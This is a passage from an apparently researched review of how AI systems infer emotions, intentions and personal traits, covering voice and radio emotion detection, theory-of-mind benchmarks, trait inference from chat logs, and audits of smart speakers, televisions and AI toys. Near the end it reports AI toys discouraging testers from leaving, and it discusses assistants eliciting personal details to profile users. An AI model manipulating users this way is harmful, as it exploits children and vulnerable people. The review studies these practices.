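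That is a high score for spontaneous speech, and there are reasons to doubt it. Most of the bad experiences involved the same assistant, which took nine seconds to reply, so the model may have learned to recognise conversations with that assistant rather than bad experiences. Ma and colleagues also don't say that they kept each person's speech entirely in either the training data or the test data. They report an accuracy of 74.56 per cent on the last fifth of the data, which is arithmetically impossible with a fifth of their 147 recordings, so they probably cut the recordings into shorter pieces. If pieces of the same conversation were in both the training and test data, the test was too easy. None of the correlations they calculated between single vocal features and ratings of trust and satisfaction remained statistically significant after correction for the number they had tried.

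### Distance, noise and other people talking

Someone holding a phone speaks almost directly into the microphone, but a smart speaker may be several metres away. *Treble10* (2025) explains that at such distances the voice reaches the microphone mixed with its own echoes and background noise. The echoes make each sound overlap the next, which blurs the small irregularities that emotion models measure.

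Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues (2025), in *BERSting at the Screams*, asked 98 actors to record themselves at home. The actors spoke and shouted nonsense such as "zebra cats walking on lamps" in seven emotions, with a phone in 19 positions, from beside the face to the far side of a wall. Even after the team fitted its last stage to their own data, the best of three emotion models was right only 32.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent for guessing.

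Shouting lowered the scores more than distance did. Scores were poor at every phone position and dropped clearly only when the phone was outside the room. One model, which the team used unmodified and which had four emotions to choose from, labelled most of the clips as anger. In a family that calls from room to room, such a model would report many arguments that weren't happening. The team counted an answer as correct if it matched the emotion the actor had meant to express. No listeners had checked whether the clips conveyed those emotions, so some of the apparent errors may be due to bad acting.

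Distance did make transcription less accurate. The best speech recogniser got 22 per cent of words wrong with the phone near the body and 45 per cent from outside the room. *FFASR* (2026) reports that several recognisers scored almost the same on close speech but very differently when the researchers simulated the same sentences in furnished rooms. In heavy noise, some of them inserted words that nobody had said. If the emotion model relies mostly on the words, these insertions can lead it to infer a mood the speaker does not have.

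Extra hardware can recover some of the loss. In *Multi-Channel Speech Enhancement for Cocktail Party Speech Emotion Recognition*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added simulated echo, noise and a second talker to a collection of acted dialogues. A system with one microphone chose the right emotion out of four 57 per cent of the time. Using several microphones raised this to 65 per cent. A voice reaches each microphone at a slightly different moment, which allows software to favour sound from one direction. Adding video of the speaker's face raised accuracy to 78 per cent. In the same test on clips from video-sharing websites, the three set-ups scored 41, 44 and 67 per cent.

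The simulation degraded only the sound, so its camera had an unfair advantage over real cameras, which often capture only the back of someone's head. The ranking of the results is still probably right. A speaker with four microphones and a camera is now on sale.

### Screening for depression

Depression lasts for weeks, so a system can pool many minutes of speech, and researchers can check its results against a psychiatrist's diagnosis. Scores are therefore much higher. In *Speech-based Clinical Depression Screening*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked for a medical technology company, recorded 152 outpatients with depression at a Beijing hospital and 118 volunteers without symptoms. Each participant talked to a psychiatrist and to a chatbot, and read a passage aloud. The software took five ten-second clips from each recording, classified each clip, and combined the results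 by vote.

In the chatbot conversations, the model correctly identified 96.7 per cent of the patients (its sensitivity) and 90.7 per cent of the healthy volunteers (its specificity). The team put all of each person's clips in either the training set or the test set, so the model can't have achieved these results by recognising voices from training.

However, the chatbot asked about symptoms of depression. A patient who answers at length about sleepless nights is easy to tell from a volunteer who has no symptoms to describe, and the neural network that produced the features picks up words as well as tone. When everyone read the same passage, sensitivity fell to 84.8 per cent and specificity to 83.0. When the team applied a standard set of purely acoustic measures to the chatbot conversations, specificity was only 63.3 per cent, so the system flagged more than a third of the healthy volunteers.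 Voice alone clearly carries some signal, but a good part of the headline result probably comes from what people said.

The task was also easier because the study compared people ill enough to attend a psychiatric clinic with people who reported no disorder. A home device would mostly record people between these two groups, such as those who are grieving, anxious, short of sleep or sick with a cold.

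Even if these figures held outside the tests, low base rates would make many of the flags wrong. In a group of 1,000 people, 50 of them depressed, the chatbot version would flag 48 of the 50 and also 88 of the healthy 950, so only about 35 per cent of those flagged would be depressed. That is useful to a doctor who can follow up with an interview, and it might be accurate enough for an advertiser to use without follow-up, since the harm from a wrong guess falls on somebody else.

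Zhang, Folarin and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying depression-related topics in smartphone-collected free-response speech recordings*, analyzed only the subject matter of speech, not its tone. They asked 265 people in a long-term depression study to record on their phones what they were looking forward to in the coming week, and grouped 3,919 answers into 29 topics. People who said they had nothing to look forward to had a median score of 13 on a standard questionnaire, where 10 or more suggests depression. Those who talked about a holiday had a median of 5. Scores were also high among people who were looking forward to sleep. Both links to high scores held in a second group of 57 people.

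In the first group, looking forward to a haircut did too, with a median of 11. Only 21 people mentioned a haircut, and the team could not explain the link. The ranges overlapped widely even for the strongest topics, and the team didn't calculate how well a topic would identify a depressed individual. But people do tell voice assistants about their plans, and noticing when the plans stop doesn't require an acoustic model.

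### Radio and Wi-Fi

Radio sensing picks up chest movement much as the Echo Time clock's ultrasound does. At 6 gigahertz, the wavelength is 5 centimetres. If a breath moves the chest 5 millimetres towards the antenna, the round trip shortens by a centimetre, a fifth of a wavelength, and the returning wave shifts by 72 degrees in its cycle. A heartbeat moves the chest perhaps half a millimetre, which shifts the wave by about 7 degrees. The receiver tracks these shifts over time and records a large, slow wave from breathing with a small, fast one from the heartbeat on top.

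*Emotion Recognition using Wireless Signals* (2016), by Zhao, Adib and Katabi of MIT, describes EQ-Radio, the best-known emotion detector built on this principle. To separate the heartbeat from breathing, they computed the chest's acceleration, since breathing moves the chest smoothly and a heartbeat jolts it. The software then searched for a shape that repeated with every beat and measured the time between beats. It used those intervals and the breathing signal as features for recognizing emotion.

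Twelve people sat and recalled memories that made them feel joy, pleasure, sadness or anger. EQ-Radio, which uses radio signals, identified the emotion 87 per cent of the time when it had trained on data from the same person and 72 per cent of the time when it had not. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. An electrocardiogram, with electrodes on the skin, did only about one percentage point better in each case. Radio was therefore almost as accurate as electrodes, and the fall from 87 to 72 per cent reflects how differently people's hearts respond to the same emotion.

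Both numbers depended on conditions that a home device wouldn't have. For each person and each day, the team recorded a neutral state and subtracted it from the later measurements. The participants also hadn't just exerted themselves. Heartbeat and breathing mostly reveal arousal, so a fast pulse could come from anger, delight, coffee or climbing stairs. To tell anger from joy, the system needs subtler differences in rhythm, which are probably the first to be lost when someone gets up and moves around.

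Emotion recognition is also harder in a new room, especially with Wi-Fi. A radar like EQ-Radio's can measure how far away each reflection is and discard those from the walls. An ordinary Wi-Fi receiver gets the direct signal and all the reflections added together, so the pattern depends on the furniture as well as the person, and a model trained in one flat may have partly learned its furniture layout. A steady breathing rate can still be recovered fairly well, because its regular rhythm is easy to detect in any room. The signal gives much weaker evidence for labels such as "sad". The small Wi-Fi depression trial in older people's homes doesn't establish whether such a system works on new people.

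### Models that combine everything

Large multimodal models take text, pictures and often sound as input, and can describe a scene as well as label it. *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested about 17 of these models on 24 emotion tasks built from existing collections. The table gives percentage accuracy on five of the tasks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, and R1-Omni, which is small enough to run on a household device.

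| Task | Labels | Even guessing | Gemini 2.5 Pro | R1-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, neutral or negative face | 3 | 33 | 78.4 | 42.3 |
| Emotion in short video clips | 6 | 17 | 72.1 | 50.9 |
| Emotion in videos of actors speaking | 8 | 12.5 | 65.0 | 24.4 |
| Emotion in TV comedy dialogue | 7 | 14 | 52.7 | 29.8 |
| Sarcastic or not | 2 | 50 | 66.6 | 53.0 |

All the commercial models in the test date from 2025 or earlier and have been replaced by stronger ones, so the Gemini column is better read as a minimum for current models. It still shows which tasks are harder. The model did well when a face clearly showed whether someone was pleased. It did worse on dialogue, where the emotion depends on who said what to whom, and was not far above chance on sarcasm. Much of the talk between Anna and Tom is of that kind.

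When Luo and colleagues told Gemini to reason step by step about what the person knew, wanted and felt, its score on TV dialogue rose from 52.7 to 58.9, but the same instruction sometimes made weaker models worse. *VoxEmo* found even larger differences with two audio models. On one collection of acted recordings, the best and worst wordings of the same request gave scores 49 points apart. A developer can therefore change how well an assistant reads emotion by editing its instructions, without changing the sensors or retraining the model.

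The gap between the two columns matters for privacy because a firm that promises to process everything on the device must, for now, either accept results similar to those in the right-hand column or use a much better small model.

### Who gets misread

An average score can hide a group for whom the system hardly works. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 50 per cent of the time for the other tenth, its overall accuracy is 77 per cent.

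Language is the best-documented difference. On eight of the 35 collections in *VoxEmo*, neither audio model reached a macro-F1 of 20 even with its best instructions. Asking one of the models to transcribe the speech first helped on the six collections of natural speech in English or Mandarin, but not on the seventh, in Urdu. The team suggests that the model had trained on too little Urdu. Accents probably have a similar effect within a language. Tuttösí and colleagues cite evidence that speech recognisers make more mistakes with regional and non-native accents, and those mistakes will affect any model that relies on the words.

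Labels for emotional voices and faces reflect the culture of the people who assign them. A model trained on labels from one country will apply those people's habits of judgment to everyone else. The effect on its test score depends on who labels the test data. If people with the same habits label both the training and test data, the score will look fine even if the model misjudges people from other countries.

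There is less evidence about age and disability, but it is easy to see how they could cause errors. The Beijing depression study matched its patients and volunteers by age, which made the comparison fair, but they averaged about 31, so the study doesn't show that the result holds at 75. Parkinson's disease stiffens the face and flattens the voice, so software may classify a person who has it as sad when they are content. Older people with mild cognitive impairment pause more when they talk to a voice assistant, so a depression detector that counts pauses could confuse the two conditions.

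Ma and colleagues found no systematic differences between demographic groups in how a bad conversation affected the voice, though nearly all their participants were English speakers recruited online. They recommend that assistants track changes from each user's normal voice instead of using fixed thresholds. EQ-Radio used neutral recordings for the same purpose. A personal baseline should help someone whose voice has always been flat. It helps less when an illness slowly flattens the voice over two years, because each month's recordings look normal compared with the previous month's.

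## Tests of whether AI models can infer intentions and personal traits

People usually work out what someone is planning from what that person does. A woman who puts on her coat and picks up the car keys is probably going out. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to work out what another person believes, wants and intends. Since 2024, several research groups have tested AI models for this ability in simulated homes. The programmer sets each character's goal, so researchers can check a model's answer against it.

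### From actions to a goal

Many of the systems built for these tests reason backwards from what a person did to what the person wanted, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the probability of the goal before the person does anything. P(actions | goal) is the probability that someone with that goal would act this way. Multiplying them gives each goal a weight, and dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities.

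Suppose Anna walks into the kitchen, and a system considers three things she might want: a glass in plain view on the table, a bag of crisps in the left-hand cupboard, and candles in the right-hand one. She walks past the glass, opens the left-hand cupboard and shuts it without taking anything. The probabilities in the first three columns of numbers are invented.

| Goal | P(goal) | P(walks past the glass) | P(opens left cupboard, takes nothing) | Product | Result |
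|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 21% |
| Crisps | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 10% |
| Candles | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.080 | 68% |

The candles started as the least likely goal and ended as the most likely. A company with a year of Anna's requests could estimate the probabilities in the P(goal) column much more accurately than a stranger could. If she had asked the speaker for a birthday-cake recipe that morning, the candles would have started with a much higher probability than the other goals.

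The other probabilities depend on what Anna believes as well as what she wants. When she reaches for the left-hand cupboard, she may want the crisps and know they are there, or want the candles and wrongly believe they are there. BIP-ALM, the system presented in *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024), therefore infers the goal and the belief together. It turns video and text into a list of objects, places and actions. A language model trained on simulated household activity then estimates how likely each action would be for someone with a given goal and belief.

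### Questions about a finished video

The MMToM-QA test has 134 videos of a simulated person looking for everyday objects, and 600 questions about what the person wants or believes. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. People scored 93.0 per cent. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model for text and images at the time, scored 44.0 per cent.

GPT-4V answered 94 per cent of the questions correctly when a character correctly believed that an object was in a container, but only 13 per cent when the character was mistaken, apparently because it confused what was in the container with what the character thought was in it. It scored 4 per cent on questions like the one about Anna, in which someone opens a container and shuts it again. Jin and colleagues suspect that the model assumed the person must want something inside. BIP-ALM scored up to 76.7 per cent overall with a much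 smaller language model.

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) added a second person. In one scene, Kevin is looking for a magazine, and Jessica sends him to a cabinet that doesn't contain it. If she knows what is in the cabinet, she is hindering him, but if she doesn't, she may be trying to help. The test has 900 questions with three options each, so guessing would score about 33 per cent. People scored 93.5 per cent, while general-purpose models scored between 42.7 per cent and 56.4 per cent (Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro).

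These models did worst when one character was working against the other. LLaVA 1.6 34B, for example, answered 93.6 per cent of the questions about beliefs correctly but only 37.2 per cent of those about whether someone was helping or hindering. Shi and colleagues argue that language models are much better at writing a lie for a character than at recognising that a character is lying. A model with this imbalance could mislead Anna more easily than it could warn her that Tom was misleading her. The researchers' own system makes use of this difference by having GPT-4o estimate how likely each remark and action would be from someone who wanted to help or to hinder. It scored 76.6 per cent, against 50.6 per cent for GPT-4o by itself.

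Scores have risen substantially since then. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) tested newer models on MMToM-QA, and *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen et al., 2026) tested a purpose-built system called PIP-ToM.

| System | MMToM-QA score, % | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0 | Jin and colleagues |
| GPT-4V | 44.0 | Jin and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.8 | Zhang, Lu and colleagues |
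| GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | Zhang, Lu and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 with step-by-step reasoning | 73.5 | Zhang, Lu and colleagues |
| MindZero, built on a small Llama model | 77.8 | Zhang, Lu and colleagues |
| AutoToM, a Bayesian method, with Gemini 3 Flash | 80.2 | Zhang, Lu and colleagues |
| PIP-ToM, with GPT-4o | 95.0 | Liao and colleagues |

Some of the improvement between GPT-4V and GPT-5.2 may come from easier input. Zhang, Lu and colleagues gave every model a written description that combined the video and the text, so the models didn't have to interpret the video themselves.

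PIP-ToM also scored 92.56 per cent on MuMA-ToM, so it roughly matches people on both tests, even though GPT-4o is an old model. It keeps a separate record of what each character has seen, heard and done, and checks which evidence is relevant to the question. Liao and colleagues tested these records on 50 stories in which an object might move while a character was away. When the character had missed the move, the system identified the character's belief correctly 22 per cent of the time without the records and 99 per cent of the time with them. It always identified the object's real location correctly. But the team designed PIP-ToM for the kinds of question used in these tests, and a home assistant has to work out which question matters.

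General-purpose models now do very well on written stories without such help. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted a set of illustrated tests that psychologists use with children, and gave a model credit for a story only if it answered every question about it correctly. On the stories that could be understood from the text alone, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 93 per cent, while a human sample scored 76 per cent without pictures and 81 per cent with them. Claude did worst in the category about what one character thinks another wants, scoring 57 per cent without pictures and 29 per cent with them. The human sample scored only 25 per cent in that category. Gemini wrote most of the stories from a template, and they are tidier than events in a household like Anna and Tom's.

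### Deciding when to act

Inferring a goal is easier from a finished video, as Anna's search shows. When she had only walked past the glass, the crisps were the most likely goal, at 53 per cent, so a robot that tried to help then would have handed her the wrong thing. Once she had the candles in her hand, her goal was certain, but she no longer needed help finding them.

A multiple-choice question also removes most of the possible goals. If a test asked only whether Anna wanted crisps or candles, the probability of candles would rise from 68 to 87 per cent, because the glass would no longer be an option. An assistant in a real kitchen has to generate the possible goals itself. It must then decide whether help is welcome, and usually it should do nothing.

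In *MindPower*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) took a step towards testing such decisions with 590 video examples from two household simulators. In 390 of them, someone has a false belief, such as thinking that an apple is still on the table after another person has put it in the refrigerator. In the other 200, the model has to infer an unstated goal. GPT-4o drafted the story scripts, and five people removed the implausible ones. The team then acted out each script in a simulator, which took 25 to 70 minutes per example. Given the whole video, a model had to describe what the people believed and wanted, and then list the actions a robot should take.

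GPT-4o produced only 2.91 per cent of the actions in the reference answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.54 per cent, and the team's own trained model 15.40 per cent. Even trained human participants scored only 26.26 per cent. The measure counts only the steps the annotators wrote down, although there are often several sensible ways to help someone find an apple.

In one scene, a man in a wheelchair tries to reach a distant cup. GPT-4o wrongly inferred that he wanted to open the refrigerator, and a smaller model wrongly inferred that he was hungry. Both seem to have guessed from what people usually do in such a room instead of from what this man was doing. A household assistant that made the same mistake would treat Anna as a typical resident even when her behaviour was unusual.

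*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, turned these scenes into a live test by connecting models to the simulators, where the models could observe events as they happened and intervene. A false belief alone isn't a reason to act. If David wrongly thinks the apple is on the table but is busy with something else, the robot should stay silent and help only once he looks for the apple and can't find it.

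The team tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and seven smaller open models, three of them built for reasoning about video. The main measure was how often a model intervened at the right time when help was needed. The best model used directly, Qwen3-VL-30B, scored 12.05 per cent. GPT-5.4 scored 10.59 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored zero. All nine were much better at not intervening when no one needed help, with scores from 87 to 100 per cent, but several achieved this by hardly ever acting. OneThinker scored 100 per cent because it did not intervene in any episode.

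The team's purpose-built system, MindClaw, stepped in at the right time in 36.63 per cent of the episodes that called for it, or 35.71 per cent according to the paper's results table. It keeps one list of where objects are and another of where each person thinks those objects are. At each step, it updates the lists, reasons about the person, acts or does nothing. It completed the task in 14.36 per cent of episodes, so timing was only part of the problem. GPT-5.4 completed 3.80 per cent, and MindClaw without its list of beliefs completed none.

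Results from *MindZero* are more favourable to current models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues had a helper watch someone do a chore in a simulated apartment, such as setting the table or loading the dishwasher, and fetch things for them. Work went 17.7 per cent faster than without help when Gemini 3 Flash inferred the goal, and 9.4 per cent faster when GPT-5.2 did. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the gain was 2.3 per cent before the team's special training and 19.1 per cent after it.

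The team also tried this with 12 students, who controlled the main character through a computer. The students worked 19.7 per cent faster with the trained small model and 23.4 per cent faster with Gemini 3 Flash, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. The helper had an easier job than the one in MindHelper because there were only a few types of chore, help was always welcome, and separate planning software turned the inferred goal into movements.

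The training method may matter more than the scores, because it doesn't require records of what people wanted. Companies have far fewer of those than records of what people did. The model proposed several possible goals, and training rewarded it for goals that made the person's observed actions likely and that a larger language model rated plausible. The method should work less well for moods, because it needs a good estimate of how a person in a given mood would act. Most people who want to set the table fetch plates, but in the Korean study of home sensors, one distressed participant opened the refrigerator more often and another less. Amazon, which sells the devices such a model might run on, helped fund the work. The paper warns that better inference of intentions could be misused for manipulation and surveillance.

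AI models are sometimes better at acting on what others know than at answering questions about it. *EnactToM* (2026) tested simulated agents on both. Gemini Pro scored 39.2 per cent for acting and 27.5 per cent for answering on the standard tasks, but 6.7 per cent for acting and 63.3 per cent for answering on the hard tasks. An agent can sometimes do the right thing without a correct account of what anyone believes, so an assistant that does poorly on such questions may still be able to influence people.

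### What simulated homes leave out

The characters in these videos are unusually purposeful. Software gives each one a goal and plans a sensible route to it, and the systems under test rely on the assumption that people behave in roughly this way. Real people sometimes go to the refrigerator because they are bored, or forget why they came into the room. Jin and colleagues report that BIP-ALM also worked on a smaller test set in which three people controlled the character, but the researchers had told these people what to look for.

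The range of goals is also narrow. Characters in MMToM-QA want objects such as a cupcake or a wine glass, while those in MuMA-ToM want to help someone, hinder them or act independently. Neither test includes characters who feel shame or fear, and Jin and colleagues list emotions among the things they hope to add later. A 2025 survey, *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, names the reliance on household settings and synthetic videos as the main limitation of tests that combine video and text.

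Real devices also provide poorer data than these tests. Even with simulated video, the vision model that Shi and colleagues used described the characters' actions correctly only 54.4 per cent of the time. It often made errors because a hand hid the object. Using the accompanying text to fill the gaps raised accuracy to 86.6 per cent, but no such text is available in a home. A motion sensor would record Anna's whole search for the candles only as movement in the kitchen.

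However, an assistant used in someone's home for years has far more history than any of these tests provide. In *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people who work on AI products to design assistants with theory of mind. The paper contrasts passing states, such as hesitation over a purchase, with the long-term preferences that recommendation software predicts from past behaviour. A stored interaction log is better suited to finding lasting traits than passing states.

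### Traits in chat histories

Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer personal attributes from people's Reddit posts. A private chat history with an AI assistant is longer and often more candid than those posts. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The participants were paid for their histories and reported their age, gender and country.

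People directly revealed personal information in 34.5 per cent of 1.24 million messages, and the median user had done so within the first 14 per cent of their history. The researchers removed messages in which people stated things like their age, gender, religion or family role, then asked Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download, to infer age group, gender and country from the rest.

The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group on weighted F1, which here runs from 0 to 1 and gives larger groups more weight. A program that always answered "India", the most common country, would score about 0.26 for country. Most of the information about country and gender was present in the first 5 per cent of a conversation history, so deleting old conversations would probably protect people very little once a company had read the first few weeks.

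The score for country may be partly due to place names. The paper's introduction describes removing names of people and places, but its methods section describes using them only to count disclosures. If a question about buses in Lagos stayed in the history, the model could have answered "Nigeria" from the city's name alone.

The model's error rate varied across groups. It misidentified half of the women as men, and it got the nationality wrong for about a quarter of the Nigerian users and half of the Pakistani users, often labeling them American or British. It did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring stereotypes. The model associated technical questions with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and contemporary interests with young people.

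Age is one proxy a company might use to find people who are easy to pressure. Based on these results, the model would not recognise Anna's father as an older user if he asked about new films. An advertiser looking for lonely widowers might then overlook him, but he also would not get any protection that depended on recognising his age.

For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also had Google search and YouTube histories. Searches revealed more about religion and income, while ChatGPT histories revealed more about age, education and voting preference. People tend to search for prices and places of worship in a few plain words, but they explain themselves to a chatbot at length. A company that holds both kinds of record, as some makers of home assistants do, could use each for the traits it reveals best.

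A smart speaker's log may contain much less. The Italian woman whose Alexa log Senette studied mostly asked for music, and nobody can infer much about voting from that. The difference should shrink as people have longer conversations with their speakers.

### Personality, health and money

Personality is harder to infer from ordinary conversation than country or gender. Psychologists often describe it with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood).

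*Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (2025) found that estimates by GPT-4o and its smaller version correlated only weakly with people's own questionnaire answers. Both models underestimated neuroticism, the trait a manipulator might most want to know about. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) compared several models on single questionnaire items. The best model's correlation was 0.05 for "is reserved", slightly negative for "is outgoing", and 0.17 for "tends to find fault with others", which accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation between people. The paper attributes the weak result for fault-finding to the fact that few people criticise others unless a question invites them to.

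Interviews give better results because they invite people to talk about themselves. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes an earlier system trained on more than 3 million job-interview transcripts. The system's estimates had an average correlation of 0.37 with personality scores, which leaves about 86 per cent of the variation unexplained. The paper also describes a study in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations reproduced the participants' answers to questions with 85 per cent accuracy.

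A home assistant could turn ordinary talk into something close to the two-hour interview by asking questions. Over several weeks, it could ask Anna how work was going, what worried her and whom she relied on, and she might take the questions as friendliness.

An assistant may not need to infer much about health, money or distress. Anna can't easily tell a smart speaker how neurotic she is, but she can ask it how to postpone a loan payment or what side effects an antidepressant has. Either question reveals a possible vulnerability, although she may be asking for her father. If the model assumes that every question is about the person asking, it would then add his debt to her profile. It might attribute the debt to him if it has a record of his visit last week and the letter he brought.

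## Audits of assistants and devices on the market

Tests on recordings and simulated homes show what software can do, but not whether Amazon or Google keeps a profile of someone like Anna. Outsiders have trouble finding out because voice assistants run on their makers' servers, which researchers can't inspect. Instead, researchers give the assistant known inputs and look for the effects in whatever they can observe.

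Audits usually use a persona, an invented customer with a new account and one strong interest. To create a dog owner, researchers register a speaker to the new account and play it scripted requests about dogs, while a control account gets no requests. A modified router records which internet addresses the speaker contacts, though encryption hides the contents. Privacy laws in Europe and California let customers request the data a company holds on them, which may include the labels it has assigned. Researchers can also compare the advertisements each account gets on ordinary websites, and sometimes the prices advertisers bid to show them. Advertisers tend to bid more for a visitor they know something about, so higher bids for the persona than for the control suggest that information from the speaker has reached advertisers.

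### Labels from voice requests

*Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues, 2024), the largest audit of this kind, relied mainly on the companies' own files. It reports 1,171 experiments with 24,530 voice queries over 20 months. Each action on an account counted as an experiment, even checking its labels, so there were fewer invented people than experiments.

In the main round, in summer 2024, the researchers opened ten accounts for each persona, using a new phone number for every account. They reset the devices between accounts and connected them all through the same internet address. ChatGPT drafted most of the questions, one researcher recorded them, and a script played them to the assistant one at a time.

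Google sorts people by relationship, income, education, home ownership, parenthood and other traits, and shows them the labels it has assigned. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues left 200 new accounts unused for a week. Google still labelled 195 of them homeowners, 195 childless and 194 "moderately high income". The researchers suggest that Google may have guessed from the IP address.

Each persona then asked up to 60 questions, by voice or on the web. The table covers the seven labels that Google assigned correctly at least once.

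| Target label | Correct by voice | Average days | Correct on the web | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 7 of 10 | 16 | 4 of 5 | 2 |
| Single | 3 of 10 | 15 | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| In a relationship | 1 of 10 | 25 | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| High school diploma | 0 of 10 | – | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| Attending college | 0 of 10 | – | 3 of 5 | 6 |
| Advanced degree | 5 of 10 | 17 | 3 of 5 | 4 |
| Renter | 8 of 10 | 20 | 5 of 5 | 1 |

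The paper gives average accuracies of 48 per cent for voice and 63 per cent for the web, but the voice average leaves out the two labels that voice never produced. Over the same seven labels as the web, voice averaged 34 per cent. Google gave the label "in a relationship" to 92 of the 200 untouched accounts, but to only one of ten accounts that started without it and were then used for weeks to ask about relationships.

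Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues describe Google as continuously refining its labels. That fits the renters, most of whom Google first labelled "homeowners", but its first guesses about income and parenthood never changed, whatever the persona asked about. Google's labelling also became slower and less accurate between rounds. On four labels, voice accuracy fell from 80 per cent in spring 2023 to 20 per cent in summer 2024 (25 per cent in the paper's table). The team can't say why, because Google can change the service at any time.

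Alexa was much more predictable. Factual questions about fashion or pets produced no labels, while commands such as adding a product to a shopping list produced the expected interest label in every account after about eight days. The paper correctly calls this 100 per cent accurate, though labelling someone who orders dog food as interested in pet supplies is an easy inference. The team found no demographic labels in Amazon's files except gender, where the customer had stated it.

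For Siri, Apple's files contained no profile, and Google accounts linked to the same phone gained no labels from Siri's searches. Apple's privacy policy does allow the company to infer interests for advertising.

The opt-outs at Google and Amazon appeared to work. When the team turned Google's personalisation off and on again, the old labels disappeared and had not returned four weeks later. Amazon's advertisements became generic after the opt-out. Only Google let people correct individual wrong labels.

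### Advertising bids

*Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues, 2023), an earlier audit first released in 2022, followed the information further, into the advertising market. The researchers created nine personas and a control, each with its own Echo speaker and Amazon account. For each persona, they installed the 50 most-reviewed skills (apps for Alexa) in one category, such as dating or religion, and then talked to them in a synthetic voice. They used a browser logged in to the same Amazon account to visit websites that hold their advertising auctions in the visitor's browser, where they could read the bids.

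Installing the skills made no clear difference to the bids. After the personas had talked to the skills, the median bid per thousand views ranged from 0.057 to 0.156, compared with 0.030 for the control. The difference was statistically significant for six of the nine personas, including the dating and religion ones.

The paper's abstract also reports bids "as much as 30× higher", but that figure compares the highest bids for the health and fitness persona with the control's average, and the overall difference for that persona was not significant. Each persona was a single account, so a quirk of one account could be mistaken for an effect of its interests. But the same accounts had drawn similar bids before anyone spoke to the speakers, so the conversations are the most likely reason for the change.

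The bids don't reveal what advertisers knew. Amazon's files listed interests for only three personas, and some of those interests were strange, such as pet supplies for the smart home persona. Among the advertisements that the team checked by hand, a few from Amazon seemed to match a persona, such as one for a dehumidifier shown to the persona that had used an air-quality skill. Others had no obvious explanation, such as a Kindle advertisement that appeared 14 times, always to the religious persona.

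Every Alexa skill that loaded contacted Amazon, and 31 of the 450 also contacted third parties. On the web, 41 outside companies matched their cookies with Amazon's, which lets the companies recognise the same visitor. Iqbal and colleagues found no clear statement in Amazon's policies that it used Alexa interactions for advertising. Amazon added one after the researchers released their results.

Neither audit could have detected a response to mood, because neither used emotional speech. Iqbal's personas spoke in a computer-generated voice, and Khezresmaeilzadeh's audit used recordings of one person, kept as neutral as possible.

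### What televisions report

Some televisions sample the picture to identify programmes, a method called automatic content recognition. The set reduces the samples to a compact code and sends it to a server, which compares it with a library of known programmes and advertisements. Manufacturers use the results to sort viewers into groups for advertisers.

*Watching TV with the Second-Party* (Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues, 2024) used routers to record the traffic of Samsung and LG televisions in Britain and the United States for an hour at a time. The LG set contacted its content-recognition server every 15 seconds and the Samsung set every minute. In an hour, the British LG set exchanged about 4.8 megabytes with the server while showing broadcast television, 4.3 with a laptop or games console plugged in, and 0.26 on the home screen. Someone who uses the set only as a monitor may therefore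 still be sending the maker a record of what they watch.

Traffic stayed close to the home-screen level while Netflix or YouTube was playing, perhaps because the streaming companies don't allow recognition. The makers' own free streaming channels triggered heavy traffic in the United States but not in Britain. Signing out of the television account made no difference. Turning off the advertising and tracking settings stopped the traffic, but tracking was on by default and the LG set had about ten settings to change.

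Anselmi and colleagues inferred all this from the size and timing of encrypted messages to addresses containing the letters "acr". They couldn't read the messages or see how a manufacturer classified a viewer. But content recognition would turn Anna's four hours of television into a list of titles. Four hours of a comedy she has already seen twice might suggest something different from four hours of football.

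### Conversations with AI toys

Testers can learn more from a toy than from a smart speaker's advertising file, because the behaviour that worries them happens in conversation. They talk to the toy as a child might and write down its answers.

The consumer group US PIRG Education Fund tested a stuffed rocket, a teddy bear and two robots in 2025, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. FlowingData (2025) quotes the group's report as finding that two of the four toys at times discouraged testers from leaving. This is the closest thing to a manipulative tactic in these audits, and the toys did not need to infer anyone's mood to use it, because the testers had said they needed to go. At least three of the toys could also record a child's voice and collect other sensitive data through facial recognition, according to The Daily Signal's *‘Trouble in Toyland’ Sounds Alarm on AI Toys* (2025).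 Miko, which makes one of the robots, warns that it may share some data with advertising partners, The National (2025) reports.

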